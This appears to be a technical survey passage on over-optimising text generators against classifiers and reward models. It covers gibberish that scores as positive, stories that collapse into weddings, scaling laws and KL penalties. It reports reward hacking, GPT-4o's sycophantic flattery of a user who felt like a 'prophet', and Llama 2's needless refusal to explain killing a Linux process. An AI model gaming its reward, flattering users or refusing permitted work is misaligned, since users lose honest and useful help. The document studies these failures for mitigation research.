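
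### Gibberish

Ziegler and colleagues trained a "mock sentiment" generator without the KL penalty and printed samples of its text. The samples began with three openings from novels, in which a woman thinks about a man she loves, a character rolls her eyes, and someone wonders whether a man was aboard an aircraft that exploded. The generator continued each opening twice, and all six continuations were "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The Amazon review classifier gave this generator's texts average log odds of about 8, which corresponds to a 0.9997 probability of being positive.

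The KL penalty does two jobs, which become visible when the divergence is split into two terms:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = -H(q) - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}[\log p(x)], \qquad H(q) = -\sum_x q(x) \log q(x)$$

$H(q)$ is the entropy of the steered generator, a measure of its variety. Keeping the divergence low therefore favours varied text through the first term and text that is probable under the base generator through the second. Ziegler and colleagues also tried a bonus for entropy alone, with a target of 30 nats, which is as much variety as picking at random from about ten trillion texts. The continuations differed from one another but were still nonsense, built from pieces such as "Love this ride instantly tightly" and the name Liam. Their average score was again about 8. Variety alone was evidently not enough, and the second term kept the text in English.

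The classifier learned from reviews written by people, so it never had to learn that a meaningless string is not positive. It also had only two labels. "Love", "easily" and "instantly" are words one might expect in a five-star review, which probably explains the high scores. If the log odds were simply a sum over words, eight words that each added 1 would reach 8, and words included only for grammar would take up space without raising the score. A transformer is more complicated than that, but it may behave similarly on text unlike its training data.

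Accuracy on a test set gives little warning of such errors. Suppose that the base generator writes one kind of high-scoring nonsense once in a million texts. A test on 10,000 of its texts has a 1% chance of including an example. A training run that samples two million texts, as Ziegler and colleagues' main runs did, would have an 86% chance of finding one even if the generator never changed. Training then makes that nonsense more common. Training can also reach the full string gradually, because one extra "easily" may raise the score a little and a second may raise it further.

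### Why a score with a ceiling is safer

The choice of score determines how much the classifier's confidence in nonsense matters. The table shows this for an invented generator with four possible continuations, the last of which is gibberish. It gives $q^*$ with the classifier's log-probability as the score, which is Bayes' rule at $\beta = 1$, and with log odds as the score at two strengths.

| Continuation | Base generator | Classifier's $p(a \mid x)$ | Bayes' rule | Log odds, $\beta = 1$ | Log odds, $\beta = 0.5$ |
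|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 60% | 0.5 | 46.9% | 4.7% | 0.005% |
| Mildly positive | 30% | 0.8 | 37.6% | 9.5% | 0.04% |
| Strongly positive | 9.99% | 0.99 | 15.5% | 77.9% | 8.9% |
| Gibberish | 0.01% | 0.9999 | 0.02% | 7.9% | 91% |

The classifier is slightly more confident about the gibberish than about the strongly positive text. Under Bayes' rule, that extra confidence increases the gibberish's weight relative to the positive text by about 1%. Using log odds with $\beta = 1$ increases it by a factor of 101, because the odds are 9,999 for the gibberish and 99 for the positive text. Halving $\beta$ squares the odds, which raises the factor to about 10,000.

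The share of gibberish rises from 7.9% to 91% between the last two columns, but the classifier's average score also rises, from 0.95 to 0.999, so the average score cannot be used to detect the problem.

Under the base generator, gibberish is 999 times less probable than the strongly positive text, a gap of 6.9 nats. Steering makes gibberish the more likely of the two once its advantage in score, divided by $\beta$, exceeds this gap. That advantage is 4.6 when the score is log odds, but only 0.01 when it is log-probability. Gibberish therefore becomes more likely below a $\beta$ of about 0.67 with log odds, and only below about 0.0014 with log-probabilities.

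A ceiling therefore makes the result far less sensitive to $\beta$, but it doesn't correct the classifier's errors. When $\beta$ is zero, there is no penalty, and any score that ranks gibberish first will produce gibberish. Capping the log odds at their value for a probability of 0.99 would prevent this in this example, because the two texts would tie and the share of gibberish could never exceed 0.1%, however small $\beta$ became. The cap would help less if the classifier also misjudged texts that score below it.

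The example is too pessimistic in one respect. A real 24-token string of nonsense is far rarer than one in ten thousand, so making any particular one likely would take a smaller $\beta$. But a real generator can produce an enormous number of such strings, and their probabilities add up.

### Every story ends at a wedding

Steered text can make sense and still be nearly the same whatever the prompt. The best-known case is an anecdote from Paul Christiano, one of Ziegler's co-authors at OpenAI. The writer Janus retells it in the 2022 essay *Mysteries of mode collapse*, warning that it went "something like this". OpenAI researchers had accidentally trained a GPT model too hard on a reward model for positive sentiment. Its stories ended up at a wedding party whatever opening it received. The transition was usually reasonable, but at least once the model inserted a section break and began an unrelated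 story about a wedding.

The evidence is second-hand and includes no samples, settings or counts. Christiano recalled that the team had used only openings from fiction as prompts, so it is not known whether the model would also have brought weddings into other kinds of text, such as recipes.

Christiano's explanation is that the reward model was poor at classifying sentiment and was probably much more confident about weddings than about other happy events. A wedding then gets the highest score however the story begins. A reward for following instructions differs because the best answer depends on the request.

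The advantage need not be large. Suppose that a wedding scores 8 and that a thousand other happy scenes, all equally likely under the base generator, score 7.5 each. The formula for $q^*$ makes the wedding $e^{0.5/\beta}$ times as likely as any one of the others:

| $\beta$ | Wedding relative to one other scene | Share of stories with a wedding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 times | 0.2% |
| 0.1 | 148 times | 13% |
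| 0.05 | 22,000 times | 96% |

The reward does not penalise this concentration, because the reward model scores one text at a time. The average reward is $\sum_x q(x)\,r(x)$, so a generator that writes one story with a score of 8 a thousand times does as well as one that writes a thousand different stories with a score of 8. Readers would prefer the varied collection, but the reward model does not score collections. Only the KL penalty favours variety, and it weakens as $\beta$ decreases.

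Janus thought that the section break might be an early form of power-seeking, since it frees the model from the constraints of the earlier text. The KL penalty suggests a simpler explanation. Suppose that a wedding in the middle of a battle scene has a base probability of $e^{-30}$. If a section break has a probability of one in a thousand, and a wedding straight after it has another one in a thousand, the penalty for the two together is about 14 nats instead of 30. A generator trained with such a penalty would learn to insert the section break first.

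The essay also describes a better documented case, in which the model repeated a template rather than a subject. OpenAI published samples from a summariser trained too hard on a reward model of human preferences. Summaries of different posts had the same format, with misspellings such as "postponees" and a plea for help spelled "pls halp".

However, similar outputs do not prove that a reward caused the similarity. Most of the essay is about text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that gave nearly the same answer every time Janus asked it whether bugs are real. When asked for a random integer up to 100, it strongly favoured 97. Janus first attributed this to reinforcement learning from human feedback, but then learned from several sources that OpenAI had trained the model another way.

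Those tests also showed that sampling more randomly is a poor remedy. Janus raised the temperature, which flattens the probabilities of the next token. At 1.4 the answers hardly changed, and at 1.9 they soon became incoherent. The stock answer was so much more probable than everything else that nonsense became likely before sensible alternatives did.

### Words in the wrong place

A third kind of damage appears within single sentences, when steering inserts a word that suits the target topic but doesn't fit the sentence. *Improving Controllable Text Generation with Position-Aware Weighted Decoding* (Gu, Feng and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which PPLM continues the opening "The potato" while being steered towards military topics. At a steering strength of 0.03, PPLM wrote about a popular European vegetable. At 0.06, it described the potato plant as the target of a massive "anti-pest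 attack" by the Chinese government. At 0.09, it called the potato one of the world's first war weapons and added "and it was war war for war".

The text began to go wrong after the words "one of the world's first". GPT-2's most likely next tokens were the beginning of "domesticated", then "vegetables", "crops" and "fruits", but steering made "war" the most likely. Gu and colleagues conclude that weighted decoding, their term for adding a weighted control signal at every token, harms fluency because it applies the control even where it isn't needed.

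An exact version of Bayes' rule would not have this problem. The factors for successive tokens cancel when multiplied, leaving a single factor for the whole text:

$$\prod_t \frac{p(a \mid x_{\le t})}{p(a \mid x_{<t})} = \frac{p(a \mid x)}{p(a)}$$

The military content can appear anywhere in the text, so "crops" should be penalized only if it makes a military ending less likely. A scorer that uses only the text so far penalizes "crops" because no military content has appeared yet. Raising the steering strength multiplies this error at every token.

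Gu and colleagues' remedy, CAT-PAW, varies the strength from token to token. In its simpler version, it adds up the probabilities that the unsteered generator gives to a list $W$ of words related to the attribute, then divides by a threshold $\tau$:

$$f = \frac{1}{\tau} \sum_{w \in W} p(w \mid x_{<t})$$

The strength for the next token is the usual setting multiplied by $f$. With a threshold of 0.1, a total probability of 0.02 would reduce steering to a fifth, and a total of 0.3 would triple it. In the potato text, CAT-PAW did not steer GPT-2 away from "crops". It then steered strongly after "the British", where GPT-2 already gave some probability to "army" and "navy", and the text went on to describe the potato as food for sailors.

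The main experiment used "My dog died" and "The food is awful", two openings that make positive text difficult. PPLM produced "My dog died when I gave him a wonderful surprise gift!" With CAT-PAW it praised the dog instead: "He was a wonderful, energetic and loving dog". Gu and colleagues ran four methods at many strengths and fitted a line to perplexity against positivity, which they measured with a held-out classifier trained on film reviews. From the slopes one can work out how much perplexity rises when the average probability of being positive goes up by 0.1:

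| Method | Rise in perplexity without CAT-PAW | Rise with CAT-PAW |
|---|---|---|
| PPLM | 13.7 | 5.7 |
| GeDi | 8.2 | 3.6 |
| FUDGE | 7.2 | 1.8 |
| DExperts | 6.5 | 3.0 |

These results support the diagnosis, since CAT-PAW changes where the control acts but not the underlying classifier or expert models. The word list might also help by favouring the obvious sentiment words that a film-review classifier rewards. But a second version, which replaced the list with a small network that predicts whether the next token will be relevant to the attribute, also reduced the slope for all four methods, though by less. Human fluency ratings changed less than perplexity did. At each method's best strength, the word-list version raised PPLM's rating from 2.73 to 3.03 out of 5 and the other methods' ratings by 0.05 or less.

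### Fluent answers that miss the point

GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025 was a different kind of failure, because the sentences were fluent and suited the conversation. In *Lecture 9* of a course on training from human feedback, Lambert gives the example of a user who said they felt like both "god" and a "prophet". GPT-4o replied, "That's incredibly powerful. You're stepping into something very big". According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

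The reward based on users' ratings can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this reward and the other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. No text classifier was at fault.

The formula for $q^*$ shows how adding a reward can reverse which of two answers is more likely. Suppose a flattering answer and a frank one are equally likely under the base generator, and the flattering one scores 1 point lower on the main reward. At $\beta = 0.1$, it is then 22,000 times less likely than the frank one. Now add a second reward on which the flattering answer scores 1.5 points higher. Its total score is then half a point higher, which makes it 148 times more likely than the frank one. These numbers are invented, as OpenAI hasn't published its own, but they illustrate how a useful signal can do a lot of harm when added to a reward that was working.

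Lambert distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones. Over-optimisation raises the model's score on new prompts too, but the score measures the wrong thing, so testing the model on new prompts with the same score will not expose the problem.

OpenAI's review had a similar weakness. Before the release, it showed the model to a small number of users and compared the results on measures that included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These users were new, but they gave the same kind of judgement that had gone into the reward, and they seemed to like the model. The automated tests also looked good, though none of those used to decide on releases measured flattery. Some expert testers, who were the closest thing to a held-out judge, said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI overruled them, which it later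 called "the wrong call".

Needless refusals, like those of the Qwen3-4B model trained only on a guard's verdict, are also fluent but miss the purpose of the score. Lambert recalls that Llama 2 Chat, a 2023 model from Meta, refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process (stop a running program) on the grounds that harming living beings is wrong. He attributes most refusals of this kind to developers' caution at the time, not to a flaw in the training algorithm.

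### Over-steering through internal activations

Recent experiments on activation steering show in more detail what happens as steering strength increases. These methods don't use a classifier's score for the text, so the results are evidence about strength but not about text classifiers.

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on two Gemma 2 models from Google. Each method had to make the model include a given concept in its answers to ordinary requests. A language model scored the answers from 0 to 2 for presence of the concept, relevance to the request and fluency. Other tests covered abilities such as mathematics and properties such as social bias. Methods with adjustable strength generally did more damage overall as they expressed the concept more strongly.

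The kind of damage depended on the method. These are changes in the three marks for the smaller model, with each method at the strength that gave it the best combined mark:

| Method | How it steers | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Steering | Instructions in the prompt | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| A-PSR | Learned directions at all layers, with strength varying by token | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
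| FLAS | Learned movement in several steps | 1.06 | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| S-PSR | As A-PSR, at one layer | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| DiffMean | Fixed direction from average activations | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

In every row of the table, the answers lost more relevance than fluency. A-PSR's text was nearly as fluent as before steering, but it often drifted from the question, so a fluency check would have missed most of the damage. DiffMean's fluency score fell almost as much as its concept score rose.

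A-PSR varies its strength by token, as CAT-PAW does, and had the largest gain in the table. But S-PSR also varies its strength and did much worse, so varying the strength can't alone explain A-PSR's result.

The comparison also qualifies the earlier finding that FLAS beats prompting on AxBench. Here, FLAS expressed the concept more strongly than prompting but lost six times as much relevance. When Yang and colleagues combined eleven measures of damage into one number, any activation method that expressed the concept more strongly than Prompt Steering also caused more damage.

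The side effects do not come only from disturbing the network at random. At low strengths, some methods improved abilities they were not aimed at, and reversing the direction removed or reversed the improvement. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model's representations of different concepts overlap, so shifting one also shifts others. Damage also tended to be greater outside English. With prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, 11 of 13 methods lost more relevance than they did in English, though most still increased the concept by a similar amount.

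Automatic checks can count damaged text as successful steering. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tried to make Llama-3.1-8B follow its developer's instructions when the user's instructions contradicted them. They added a fixed direction to the model's activations and used simple programs to check which instruction each answer followed. At one setting, the programs counted 27.6% of the answers as following the developer's instruction, although 98.3% of all answers were repetitive loops.

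They therefore added a filter for broken text and calculated the success rate only among answers that passed. With their best direction, that rate rose from 13.2% without steering to 53.0% at a strength of 7. It then levelled off, and repetition became severe at 10. This is a better measure, but readers also need to know how many answers passed. If 98.3% of a test's 768 answers are loops, only 13 remain, and a high success rate among those would mean little.

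Some answers are distorted without looping. In one test, the user asked how to save money, with the developer requiring the present tense and the user requiring the past tense. At a strength of 5, the model used the future tense and denied that the user could save anything: "You will not be able to find any practical ways". It also ruled out home cooking, holidays and bargains. The checking program recorded a success because it counted past-tense verbs and treated their absence as the present tense. In another test, the model had to open an explanation of photosynthesis with "Hello". It did so, then said it couldn't engage in conversation and gave a much shorter explanation than the unsteered model.

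## Finding the steering strength at which gains stop

Stronger steering usually improves text at first, but too much makes it worse. Finding the best strength requires measuring quality at many strengths with something other than the steering classifier's score, which is expensive if people have to read all the text. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a model in place of human readers.

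### A reward model in the role of the truth

The three OpenAI researchers treated the score from a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" score, as the true quality of a text. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers to ordinary instructions, always marking the higher-scoring answer as better. They set aside a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train smaller reward models, the "proxies", which had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. In most experiments the generator was a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters, which they steered towards high proxy scores with either best-of-$n$ sampling or PPO.

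As steering increased, the average gold score rose, peaked and fell, while the proxy score kept rising. This is *over-optimisation*, measured against a known truth. Results for single prompts were much less regular. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 samples by proxy score was "A sponge". The best of 100 was a sentence about a tornado, which had a higher proxy score than the sponge (0.90 against 0.23) but a lower gold score (−0.34 against 0.48). The best of 30,000 was about a pothole and had a higher gold score than the sponge. Finding the peak therefore requires averaging over many prompts.

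Two simple formulas fit the averages. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the base generator, the gains in gold score are

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The unit is one standard deviation of the gold score. Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are coefficients fitted to the measured curves, separately for each formula and proxy. They are not steering settings and are unrelated to PPLM's step size $\alpha$ or the penalty weight $\beta$ in the formula for $q^*$.

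Gao and colleagues chose their formula for best-of-$n$ after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000 samples (about 10 nats). The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails at very small divergences, where its slope is infinite.

### Where the peak lies

The best-of-$n$ curve peaks where its slope, $\alpha - 2\beta d$, is zero. That gives

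$$d_{\text{peak}} = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R_{\text{peak}} = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

Suppose $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$. The gain peaks at 1.25 when $d = 2.5$, a divergence of 6.25 nats. It falls to zero at $d = 5$, or 25 nats, and beyond that the steered text is worse than the base generator's.

The curve is quite flat near its peak at 6.25 nats, so stopping a little early saves most of the computation and loses little of the gain. By the usual formula for best-of-$n$, reaching the peak takes about 1,400 samples per answer. With about 150 samples, the divergence is 4 nats and the gain is 1.2, which is 96% of the maximum.

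For reinforcement learning, the same calculation gives a peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, the peak gain is 1.8, at a divergence of about 20 nats. The decline is more gradual than for best-of-$n$: the gain reaches zero at about 7.4 times the peak's divergence, compared with four times for best-of-$n$.

A KL divergence that suits best-of-$n$ may be wrong for reinforcement learning, and vice versa. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning reaches a far larger KL divergence than best-of-$n$ before it produces the same improvement or the same damage. Some changes to a generator increase the divergence without affecting the proxy score or the gold score. When they plotted the gold score against the proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

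Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, which means less over-optimisation. More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons, since proxies trained on fewer barely beat chance. Collecting four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times made no difference. The gold score peaked at almost the same divergence when the generator had 6 billion parameters.

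Someone with a trusted judge could use the best-of-$n$ formula to estimate the peak without generating badly over-steered text. The gain divided by $d$ is $\alpha - \beta d$, so they could measure the gain at a few moderate values of $n$, fit a straight line and estimate the peak at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. The estimate would be rough, particularly if the judge is a small group of readers.

Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained generators to summarise Reddit posts with DPO and two related methods, then had GPT-4 compare the results with the summaries in the dataset. Win rates rose and then fell as the divergence grew. Runs with weak KL constraints often peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data. The reinforcement-learning formula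 fitted these win rates well, but a quadratic in $d$, the shape of the best-of-$n$ formula, fitted about equally well, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact curve.

Neither study covers token reweighting with a classifier. Gao and colleagues list GeDi-style steering among the methods still to be explored.

### Why noise alone does not cause the fall

Part of the gap between proxy and gold scores comes from random errors in the proxy. Choosing the texts with the highest proxy scores favours those whose errors happened to raise their scores. This is *regressional Goodhart*, one form of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it.

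Suppose the proxy score is the gold score $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, and both are normally distributed. The expected gold score of a text with proxy score $c$ is then

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X + Z = c] = \mathbb{E}[X] + \big(c - \mathbb{E}[X] - \mathbb{E}[Z]\big)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

The fraction is the slope of the line that best predicts quality $X$ from the proxy score $X + Z$. If the noise $Z$ has the same variance as quality, the fraction is one half, so a text 4 points above average on the proxy is expected to be only 2 points above average in quality. If the noise has three times the variance of quality, the fraction is one quarter, and the same text is expected to be only 1 point above average in quality.

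The fraction is positive as long as quality varies, so a higher proxy score always means a higher expected gold score. This kind of noise can therefore make the gains smaller than expected but cannot reverse them.

Gao and colleagues think that most of the fall comes from *extremal Goodhart*, in which steering produces text for which the proxy's learned rules no longer hold. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. They had seen this in other experiments, where steered generators wrote very long answers to questions that needed short ones. They interpret a reduced $\alpha$ as the effect of noise, and $\beta$ as mostly the effect of extremal errors, but did not measure the two causes separately.

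The effect of noise depends on its distribution. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that independent errors can cancel the gain if they are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of large errors falls more slowly than exponentially with their size. Selecting for ever higher proxy scores then finds texts with enormous errors and ordinary quality. In the limit, the expected quality returns to that of the base generator.

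A KL penalty offers little protection in this case. Suppose that once in $10^{18}$ attempts, the base generator writes a text that the classifier overrates by a million points. Raising the frequency of that text to one in 100,000 adds 10 points to the average score but produces a divergence of only about 0.0003 nats. When errors are independent and light-tailed, such as normally distributed ones, rare overrated texts cannot raise the average this much with so little divergence. Kwa and colleagues show that weakening the penalty can then increase true quality without limit, if quality has no upper limit.

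Scores from two open reward models seemed mostly light-tailed. In one calculation, a text optimised for a high score was assumed to make up 1% of a generator's outputs. The divergence was 13.35 nats, and the average reward rose by only 0.026. But real errors are probably not independent of quality, so light tails don't rule out over-optimisation. A bounded score rules out the heavy-tailed failure, which is another reason to prefer a classifier's probability to its log odds.

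### How much steering the data can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, connect the best divergence to the amount of training data. If a proxy learns from $M$ comparisons and the generator may move at most $K$ nats, the attainable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\, K)}$$

Their theory imagines a large pool of possible answers whose gold scores are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Any given prompt makes a fraction $p$ of the pool relevant. Two separate limits apply to the gain:

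- A generator that moves $K$ nats can gain at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, however good its information is.
- $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt. The data contain no information about the others, so their expected score is just the average. The best of $m$ draws from a normal distribution is on average no more than $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above the mean.

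Together, with a small correction for prompts that have no relevant answers in the data, these limits give

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Aouad and colleagues also construct a dataset and a proxy that come within a constant factor of this bound.

They conclude that $K$ should be close to $\log(pM)$. A smaller budget doesn't make full use of the data, and a larger one risks over-optimisation. If $p$ is 1%, the budget should be about 6.9 nats for 100,000 comparisons and 9.2 for a million. Ten times as much data increases the attainable gain by only about 15%. Since $p$ is a theoretical quantity that would be hard to measure, the rule is more useful for adjusting a budget, by adding 0.7 nats each time the data doubles, than for choosing one from scratch.

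To test the theory, they used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold standard and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy they found the highest gold score that best-of-$n$ reached with up to 8,192 samples. For the smallest proxy, a formula based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$.

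However, $\log M$ explained 99.0%, and did slightly better than $\sqrt{\log M}$ when the smallest proxy learned from noisy labels. The two functions have almost the same shape over this range, so the experiments are good evidence of sharply diminishing returns but weaker evidence for the square root. The fits also describe the peak's height, not its position, so they support the rule for choosing $K$ only indirectly.

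The theory explains why gains level off but not why they reverse. Its ideal proxy gives each answer its expected gold score given the data, so optimising it too hard brings no further gain but, on average, does no harm. A trained model can be wrong with high confidence about texts that its data do not cover, and steering then makes the output worse.

The theory assumes pairwise comparisons, while an ordinary classifier learns from labels on single texts. The counting argument still works, because $L$ labelled texts carry information about at most $L$ texts, which replaces $2pM$ with $pL$. But Aouad and colleagues sampled their training answers from the generator they steered, whereas labels on film reviews may be relevant to very few continuations of a novel, which would make $p$ tiny. A positive-or-negative label also can't show which of two positive texts is more positive. On the other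 hand, a classifier can learn from one review that "wonderful" is positive and apply this to thousands of other texts. The theory rules this out by assuming that scores are independent.

The law therefore gives a reason to expect slow returns from extra labels, but it shouldn't be used to calculate $K$ for a sentiment classifier. It fits the finding by Ziegler and colleagues that 20,000 human choices were hardly better than 5,000. If we treat each choice as one comparison and set $p = 1$, the law predicts that the larger set would increase the gain by only about 8%. The law doesn't account for labels that measure the wrong thing, as the Amazon labels did for fiction.

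### Whether the KL penalty is needed

Ziegler and colleagues considered the KL penalty essential because their classifier-trained generator wrote gibberish without it. The penalty was also part of the task, since they asked labellers to judge style and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

Gao and colleagues set the penalty to zero in nearly all their reinforcement-learning runs. When they varied it, the gold score depended only on how far the generator had diverged from its starting point. A penalty made training settle at a smaller divergence, much as stopping early would. At any given divergence, it increased the proxy score but not the gold score. They warn that this result may depend heavily on training settings. Even the runs without a penalty were somewhat constrained, because PPO limits each update.

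The two findings are compatible because the groups made different comparisons. Ziegler's group compared the ends of long runs with and without a penalty, while Gao's group compared runs at the same divergence. One could stop a run without a penalty at a moderate divergence, before its output becomes nonsense.

Early stopping may not work as well with a sentiment classifier. Gao's gold model judged whole answers, so penalising incoherence could help its proxies match its scores. It would do almost nothing to help a classifier predict sentiment. In Gao's runs without a penalty, the generator gained less proxy score per nat, so more of its movement did not raise the score. With a sentiment classifier, some of that movement might damage grammar or relevance without lowering the reward. A direct test would stop an unpenalised sentiment run at 10 nats and ask readers to compare its text with that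 of a penalised run held at 10 nats. Neither group reports such a test.

Later experiments suggest that the way a penalty is applied can matter as well as the distance it allows. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking*, a 2026 paper, compares two ways of loosening it in stages. One divides $\beta$ by the number of the current stage. The other keeps $\beta$ fixed but measures the divergence from the generator that the previous stage produced. If every stage reached its optimum, the results would be identical, because the second stage of the resetting method would give

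$$q_2 \propto q_1\, e^{r/\beta} \propto p\, e^{2r/\beta}$$

which is the target for $\beta/2$. In practice, loosening $\beta$ beat a fixed penalty, and resetting the reference beat both. The paper's explanation is that resetting keeps the generator close to a region where the reward model has already proved reliable.

No version of the KL penalty corrects the score itself. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that the penalty controls how far a generator moves but not the direction. In tests on a model with 1 billion parameters, stronger penalties kept the divergence low, but a method that suppressed updates where the reward model seemed unreliable reached a higher gold score. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) saw no improvement from a KL penalty when they trained generators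 with language models as judges.

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a "last-resort hedge" and cites recent large training runs that succeeded without one. Those runs trained models to reason, in one case with rewards from fixed rules, so they are weak evidence about classifiers that can score nonsense as happy. Steering with a narrow classifier still seems to require some limit on divergence, either a penalty or early stopping.

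### Thresholds, inputs and timing

The most direct way to choose a strength is to try many and discard those that damage the text too much. In *Steering Without Breaking*, Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026) generated 200 samples at each of 20 strengths for four diffusion language models. They kept only the strengths at which perplexity stayed below 100 and fluency, scored by a language model, was at least half that of unsteered text. From these, they chose the strength at which separate classifiers were most confident of the target attribute.

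Such thresholds need checking for each generator. For the LLaDA model, Zhou and colleagues relied on fluency scores because strong steering made the text repetitive, which made perplexity misleading. Half the original fluency is also a lenient standard. For the DREAM model, average fluency fell from 3.75 to 2.05 out of 5 when they steered one attribute at constant strength. It fell to 1.69, which is below half, when they steered several at once, so they do not seem to have enforced the rule in every case.

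A single strength can also be too weak for one input and too strong for another. In-Distribution Steering, which Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, developed for activation steering, calculates a new strength for every token and layer. It first records the activations for prompts on which the model already behaves as desired, and reduces them to a few dimensions. It then measures how far a new activation is from the centre of this group, using the Mahalanobis distance, which counts a deviation as larger in directions where the group varies little. The limit $\epsilon$ is the distance within which 95% of the group falls. With $h$ as the activation and $v$ as the steering direction, the method solves

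$$\max \alpha \quad \text{such that} \quad D(h + \alpha v) \le \epsilon$$

This is a quadratic equation, so solving it takes little computation. In one dimension, suppose the group is centred on 5 and the limit is 2 on either side. An activation of 1 gets a push of 6 and an activation of 4 gets a push of 3, so both end at 7. The method therefore steers to the far edge of the familiar region, not its centre. If no push in the given direction can reach the region, the method chooses the push that gets closest.

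Across three open-ended tasks and six models, In-Distribution Steering corrected more unwanted answers than the methods it was compared with. It averaged 0.55 on a measure with a maximum of 1, compared with 0.32 for a fixed strength of 1 and 0.18 for MERA, another adaptive method. Average perplexity was 4.7, 4.3 and 7.7 respectively. Vogels and colleagues had tuned MERA's threshold on a spam-filtering task, which may partly explain its poor results. On the refusal task, a fixed strength did about as well as In-Distribution Steering for several models and usually had lower perplexity, so adapting to the input was not always worthwhile.

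In diffusion models, the timing of steering matters too. Zhou and colleagues tracked internal features associated with topic and sentiment while a small model, MDLM, revised its drafts. Half of the topic signal had appeared after 2% of the steps, and half of the sentiment signal after 23%. Steering at full strength throughout therefore disturbs the text at many steps when it is too early or too late to change the attribute.

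If steering with strength $\alpha_t$ at step $t$ adds $s_t\alpha_t$ to the attribute and does damage $\frac{1}{2}c_t\alpha_t^2$, the best schedule for a fixed total damage has $\alpha_t \propto s_t/c_t$. For example, if only one of ten steps with equal $c_t$ affects the attribute, steering only at that step produces about 3.2 times the effect of steering evenly across all ten for the same total damage. The true values of $s_t$ and $c_t$ are unknown, so the method sets each step's strength according to how quickly the attribute's features normally grow at that step.

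On MDLM, timed steering of single attributes gave almost the same classifier confidence as constant steering (89.1% versus 89.5%) but lowered perplexity from 86.3 to 59.7, closer to the 46.0 of unsteered text. Results also depended less on the overall strength when steering was timed. Using one setting for all seven combinations of attributes, instead of tuning each, reduced confidence by an average of 9.1 percentage points with constant steering and 0.6 with timed steering. The gains were least reliable on DREAM, where all the attributes emerged late and at nearly the same time.

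### More cautious scores

Instead of limiting the strength, one can make the score less tempting to exploit. A common approach is to train several classifiers and subtract a penalty for disagreement:

$$r_{\text{cautious}}(x) = \bar r(x) - \lambda\, s(x)$$

Here $\bar r(x)$ is the classifiers' average score and $s(x)$ is the standard deviation of their scores. Suppose three classifiers give a piece of gibberish log odds of 9, 2 and −1, and give an ordinary happy sentence 4, 3.5 and 3. The averages are similar, at 3.3 and 3.5. With $\lambda = 1$, the gibberish's score drops to about −0.9 and the happy sentence's only to 3.1.

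Aouad and colleagues cite earlier work in which ensembles and pessimistic scores reduced over-optimisation. They also cite a theoretical result in which optimising a pessimistic estimate succeeds where optimising the plain estimate can fail. But classifiers trained on the same data can make the same mistake, and then the level of disagreement between them doesn't reveal it.

The practical results are mixed. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an ensemble of three reward models with a penalty for uncertainty had a win rate of 5.9% on a summarisation task, while the paper's own method reached 60.0% with one reward model of the same size. The ensemble was a baseline for that method, so tuning the ensemble better might have narrowed the gap.

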